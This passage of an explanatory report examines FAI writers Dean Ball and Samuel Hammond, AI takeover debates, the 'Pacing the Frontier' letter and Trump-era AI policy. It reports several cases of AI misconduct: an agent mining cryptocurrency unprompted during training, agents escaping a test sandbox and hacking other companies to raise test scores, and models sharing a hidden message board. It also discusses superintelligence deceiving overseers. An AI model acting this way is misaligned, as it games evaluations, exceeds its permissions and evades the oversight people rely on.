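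A reader commenting on Ball's essay identified its most important premise, arguing that Ball must expect AI to stall before it can automate the economy. The reader reasoned that people build chip factories and run economies without being able to predict rivers 50 years ahead, and that an AI able to do all economically useful work would need no more foresight than they have. The reader asked Ball to name the tasks AI would never manage. Ball does say in the essay that he doubts AI will replace most human labour, but only in a clause, while he devotes pages to the limits of a perfect predictor.

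The Substack writer alont addressed each of the four obstacles in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*. On capital, alont cited ROME, an experimental agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to. On complexity, alont argued that an AI only needs to handle the world better than people do. On hidden knowledge, alont pointed to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project and nine TSMC engineers caught photographing confidential chip designs. Finally, alont thought human oversight would fail because a superintelligence could deceive its overseers.

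Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Mining a little cryptocurrency does not show that an AI could finance a takeover. The Soviet Union still needed years and a huge industrial effort to build a bomb after its spies had delivered the plans. alont also imagines freezing the world for a day while 10,000 copies of an AI think at ten times human speed, which adds up to about 274 years of work. But nobody could run experiments in a frozen world, and Ball's point was that thinking cannot replace them.

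Events since then have challenged Ball's argument most on oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training in response, so the incident was recoverable. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only after the hack that its models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training.

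The replies refute Ball's inference that an AI would have to predict everything to take over. Dictators have seized whole countries with ordinary human foresight. The obstacles Ball describes are still reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by a system that starts with no money, machines or authority. They offer much less protection once people have given AI those things, but the critics have not shown how likely a takeover would then be.

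### From a pause to pacing

Drayson reports that FAI's Blaine Dillingham argued against a pause at a 2026 Oxford-style debate in Chicago, hosted by Portal Innovations and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work. The motion was that AI labs "should pause development of frontier models until governance catches up", according to BlueDot Impact's *The AI Safety Debate*.

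In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a milder request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

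Ball signed the open letter three weeks after starting at OpenAI. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". In August he said he meant a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

Ball's view of automated research seems to have changed. In the debate with Tegmark, he had played down the special danger of AI improving itself, arguing that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop had ever run out of control. Tegmark replied that humans had always been in the loop. The letter's warning is close to Tegmark's. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording, so Ball's signature also matched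 his employer's position.

Ball remains an optimist. In August he argued that with "even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz attributed this optimism to Ball's modest view of what superintelligence will be, and thought moderate prudence would not be enough if that view is wrong.

Samuel Hammond made a more urgent case that month, in a long post that Mowshowitz quoted. Human delays used to give researchers time between new models to test them, and other people time to prepare. Hammond expected that once AI did all the research, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 would happen at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. He listed rogue AI, runaway concentration of power and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the possible results. He wanted to create artificial "buffers" between big advances.

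Hammond based his proposal on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements. AI companies would share safety practices, report incidents, pay for an independent body to test their models, and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. This is much milder than the ban that Ball had opposed, but it would still give a small group of companies a say over how fast each of them could move. It would not bind Chinese developers, a problem Hammond proposed to leave until the American companies had agreed among themselves.

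## Party politics and the accusations from both sides

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Samuel Hammond posted "The EA case for Trump 2024" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He argued that effective altruists should want Donald Trump to win, though he noted that most of them are Democrats.

Hammond is not quite an effective altruist. His reasons, given in *Why I'm not (exactly) an Effective Altruist* (2022), mostly concern utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever one does the most good overall. He thinks people learn what they owe each other from families, professions and communities, and that moral theories only put those habits into words. In his view, effective altruists get this backwards by treating the theory as the foundation. For example, he would not steal a colleague's lunch to feed a homeless person, even if the theft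 increased total happiness.

But Hammond thinks utilitarian reasoning suits public policy, where one decision can affect millions of people. At work, he wrote, he was "not that far off from your typical EA", and the movement's ideas about giving cash to the poor had influenced his research on child allowances. The 2024 essay relies on this distinction. Hammond treated the election as a policy decision and compared the likely results, considering Trump's character only where it might affect them.

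### The case for Trump

Most of the essay is about other subjects. Hammond cited an estimate that drug price controls passed under President Biden would prevent 135 new medicines by 2039. He credited Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's Covid vaccine programme, with saving 140,000 American lives. He found Trump hardest to defend on immigration. But he thought AI could matter more than all of these, because the next president might be in office when companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

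Hammond based his argument about AI on a theory of the two parties from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins. They describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups that want specific things from government, and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Hammond reasoned that because the dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical, a party that acts on ideas might respond to them sooner than one that waits for its members to complain. His example was Operation Warp Speed. No lobby had asked Trump for a vaccine policy, and Hammond traced the programme to libertarian economists on the White House staff.

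He expected Democrats to focus on AI bias and discrimination, and to let established interests block the reforms that advanced AI would require. "Would you entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten?" he asked, naming the head of a large teachers' union.

Hammond, who sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a plan for a conservative administration led by the Heritage Foundation, also reported that Trump's "supposed shadow transition takes AGI and its associated risks seriously". This was weak evidence of Trump's own views, because he publicly distanced himself from Project 2025 during the campaign. Trump had called advanced AI "alarming and scary", but thought it would be scarier if China built it first. Hammond shared this concern about China, and wrote that if the first country to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, that country had to be the United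 States.

Many readers objected that the "EA case" left out most of what effective altruists care about. The most detailed critic on the forum began with PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. PEPFAR, which George W. Bush created, was the best argument for Republican presidents, but the critic said Trump had reduced its funding. Hammond had not discussed PEPFAR, nor had he mentioned factory farming, which many effective altruists consider one of the world's greatest wrongs.

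The same critic pointed out that Biden had already signed an executive order on AI safety, which Trump was promising to repeal without offering anything better. But the critic objected most sharply to the race with China, and considered it a dubious plan with a poor record to build a doomsday machine first because someone worse might build it. The critic thought effective altruists had probably done their greatest harm by spreading this idea among AI companies, and might do still more by spreading it to governments. Even someone who accepted that there was a race could prefer better computer security and a more cooperative tone.

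Some commenters supported Hammond. One recalled a speech in London in which Kamala Harris, then vice-president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that deprived an elderly man of his health insurance was not "existential for him". That fits Hammond's prediction that Democrats would turn to existing harms, though another commenter suggested that Harris might simply have found it easier to build support around those harms. A third defended Trump at great length, arguing among other things that foreign leaders' uncertainty about him made war less likely.

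### Trump's record on AI risk

*Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, a post on the same forum, compared Hammond's essay and two similar ones with the first months of the new term. Trump had repealed Biden's order immediately. The next day, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a huge data centre project, at the White House, and Trump promised to use emergency powers to approve more power stations. Two days after that, he signed his own AI order on keeping AI systems free of ideological bias.

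Hammond conceded that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning most results so far had come from the bad end of the range he expected. His official position was still "too soon to tell". The writer Richard Hanania, who had made one of the other two cases, said the same month that voting for Trump had been a mistake.

The review gave Hammond credit on one point, that the administration did concentrate on China, as he had wanted. It also criticized all three essays for relying too much on the history of the Republican Party and too little on Trump as an individual. This criticism especially damages Hammond's argument about AI, because it was almost entirely about the parties.

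An Anthropic employee's public resignation on 8 September 2026 drew enormous attention to AI risk, and the heads of several leading companies backed plans to slow development if necessary. Trump rejected an international slowdown. He also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", as Johnston (2026) recounts in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* A Pentagon account posted that the country wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the administration was hostile to regulation partly because of competition with China and partly because it feared a slowdown would sink the stock market.

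Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agreement mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now taking responsibility.

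Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the problem of controlling models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The group also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who had recently called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous", to set up a system for reporting incidents.

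On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for missing that date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

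Hammond was therefore partly right. An administration that commissions a report on whether people can control AI models is taking the problem at least somewhat seriously, and outside audits are close to what he has recommended. But he argued that Republicans would deal well with a danger that was still theoretical. The accord came 20 months into the term, when the danger was no longer theoretical. OpenAI's agents had already hacked other companies, and Basu describes the accord as a response to a run of safety failures.

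Hammond's contrast between a party of interests and a party of ideas also looks weaker now, because the AI industry has become a powerful interest group. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. But Hammond's claim was a comparison, and none of this shows that Harris would have done better.

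His claim that AI safety did not divide the public by party was better supported. He had cited a poll in which 69% of voters, and 64% of Republicans, supported Biden's order. In September 2026, after the administration had begun attacking "doomers", a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Accusations from the right

FAI has drawn conservative suspicion despite Hammond's support for Trump. On 5 May 2026 the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site that the Heritage Foundation started, questioned the politics of three groups, including FAI, that had advised Anthropic on its election safeguards. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (2026), Lucas listed FAI's money from left-leaning donors, including $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation and $350,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, both in 2024, and $976,000 from the two Coefficient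 Giving grants. Lucas added that Dustin Moskovitz had given $38 million to a group supporting Harris.

The article was fairer than its headline, which described the three groups as "flush with left-leaning cash". Lucas also reported that the conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations had each given FAI more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, and that FAI belongs to a network of conservative and libertarian think tanks.

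FAI's president, Zach Graves, replied that no single funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. He said FAI's work helps funders shape their thinking about AI, "not the other way around". His figure may be correct for 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with Packard's $1.7 million grant. If FAI had counted the whole grant as income in 2024, it would have needed more than $17 million in revenue that year to stay under 10%, and its total assets were only $3.7 million. Packard may have spread the payments over several years.

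The story was also rather late as a charge about Coefficient Giving, since the exit grant dated from 2024. Lucas did not mention Jaan Tallinn, a larger and more current source of AI safety money. Moskovitz's money returned in 2026, so the question of influence is also a current one.

Hammond published his case for Trump in the same election in which Moskovitz spent $38 million supporting Harris, which is good evidence that Moskovitz did not buy FAI's partisan loyalty. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Coefficient Giving paid for work on AI safety, and a think tank with funding for a subject will usually write more about it, even if the donor never asks for a particular conclusion.

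David Sacks, then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted its benefits.

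Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), which covers the dispute, mentions neither FAI nor anyone who works there. But FAI has received money from two of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list. Judging organisations only by their funders would therefore place FAI in the "complex", even though it has published articles against a ban on superintelligence.

Sacks's evidence about public opinion was thin too. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that grants caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

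In 2025 Congress was considering a rule that would make chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to Chinese ones. Nvidia stood to sell as much as $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year, and its lobbyists portrayed the rule as the work of left-wing "doomers". This baffled the Republicans who had proposed it. The Senate sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, called the rule an "America First amendment".

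There is no sign that Nvidia named FAI or its staff. But the label "doomer" could easily have applied to them, since FAI supports export controls and takes AI safety money. Nvidia used the word broadly enough that it could include a China hawk with no interest in runaway AI.

A third campaign began in September 2026. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked AI safety advocates and found that many came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. One of those groups was Alliance for the Future, whose board had included FAI's Jon Askonas. People connected with FAI have therefore been on both sides of this dispute. Johnston searched for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so the analysis is better evidence of who was most vocal than of whether anyone coordinated them.

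### Accusations from the safety side

FAI's critics among people worried about AI are much less prominent than Sacks or Nvidia. In November 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that conservative think tanks like FAI "are probably overall accelerating the AI race". The remark was an aside in an argument about whether Coefficient Giving's spending on housing and science policy could embarrass the movement. FAI came up because it had co-hosted a conference that Open Philanthropy sponsored. The commenter gave no evidence for the charge, and FAI does not appear to have answered it.

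There is a case for the accusation, however. Hammond told effective altruists in 2024 that America had to build AGI before China, which is the message his most detailed critic did not want governments to hear. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Daniel King works on getting electricity to data centres. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger could reasonably blame every organisation that has encouraged it.

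But FAI's writers have also supported measures that could ease the race. Ball has favoured regular talks with China, and Hammond has proposed coordinated delays. Export controls slow Chinese developers but may also convince Beijing that it is in a race. FAI's contribution to the race is probably small next to that of the AI companies, which have far more money and their own reasons to hurry.

Ball's manner has also drawn a complaint from the LessWrong poster who compared AI to a tiger cub. Replying to the commenter who wanted fairer treatment of Ball's position, the poster wrote that Ball himself "supports and praises" contemptuous rhetoric, and cited a passage saying that people on the far left yearn to submit society to "mobs, international councils, or communist China". According to the poster, the passage blamed them for resistance to data centres.

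That passage was not about AI safety researchers, though some of them do want international bodies to oversee AI. The other example is more directly about them. In his essay on superintelligence, Ball mocks "the tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind", which he thinks answers every doubt about what a superintelligence could do by repeating that it is superintelligent. This caricatures his more careful opponents, several of whom had offered detailed accounts of how an AI might gain power.

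The commenter still thought Ball argued in good faith and deserved the benefit of the doubt. The commenter pointed out that Ball had changed his mind in public and had said more recently that alignment might again become a central issue for him, depending on how well it worked in models smarter than people. The author agreed to consider softening the post. Ball did not join the discussion.
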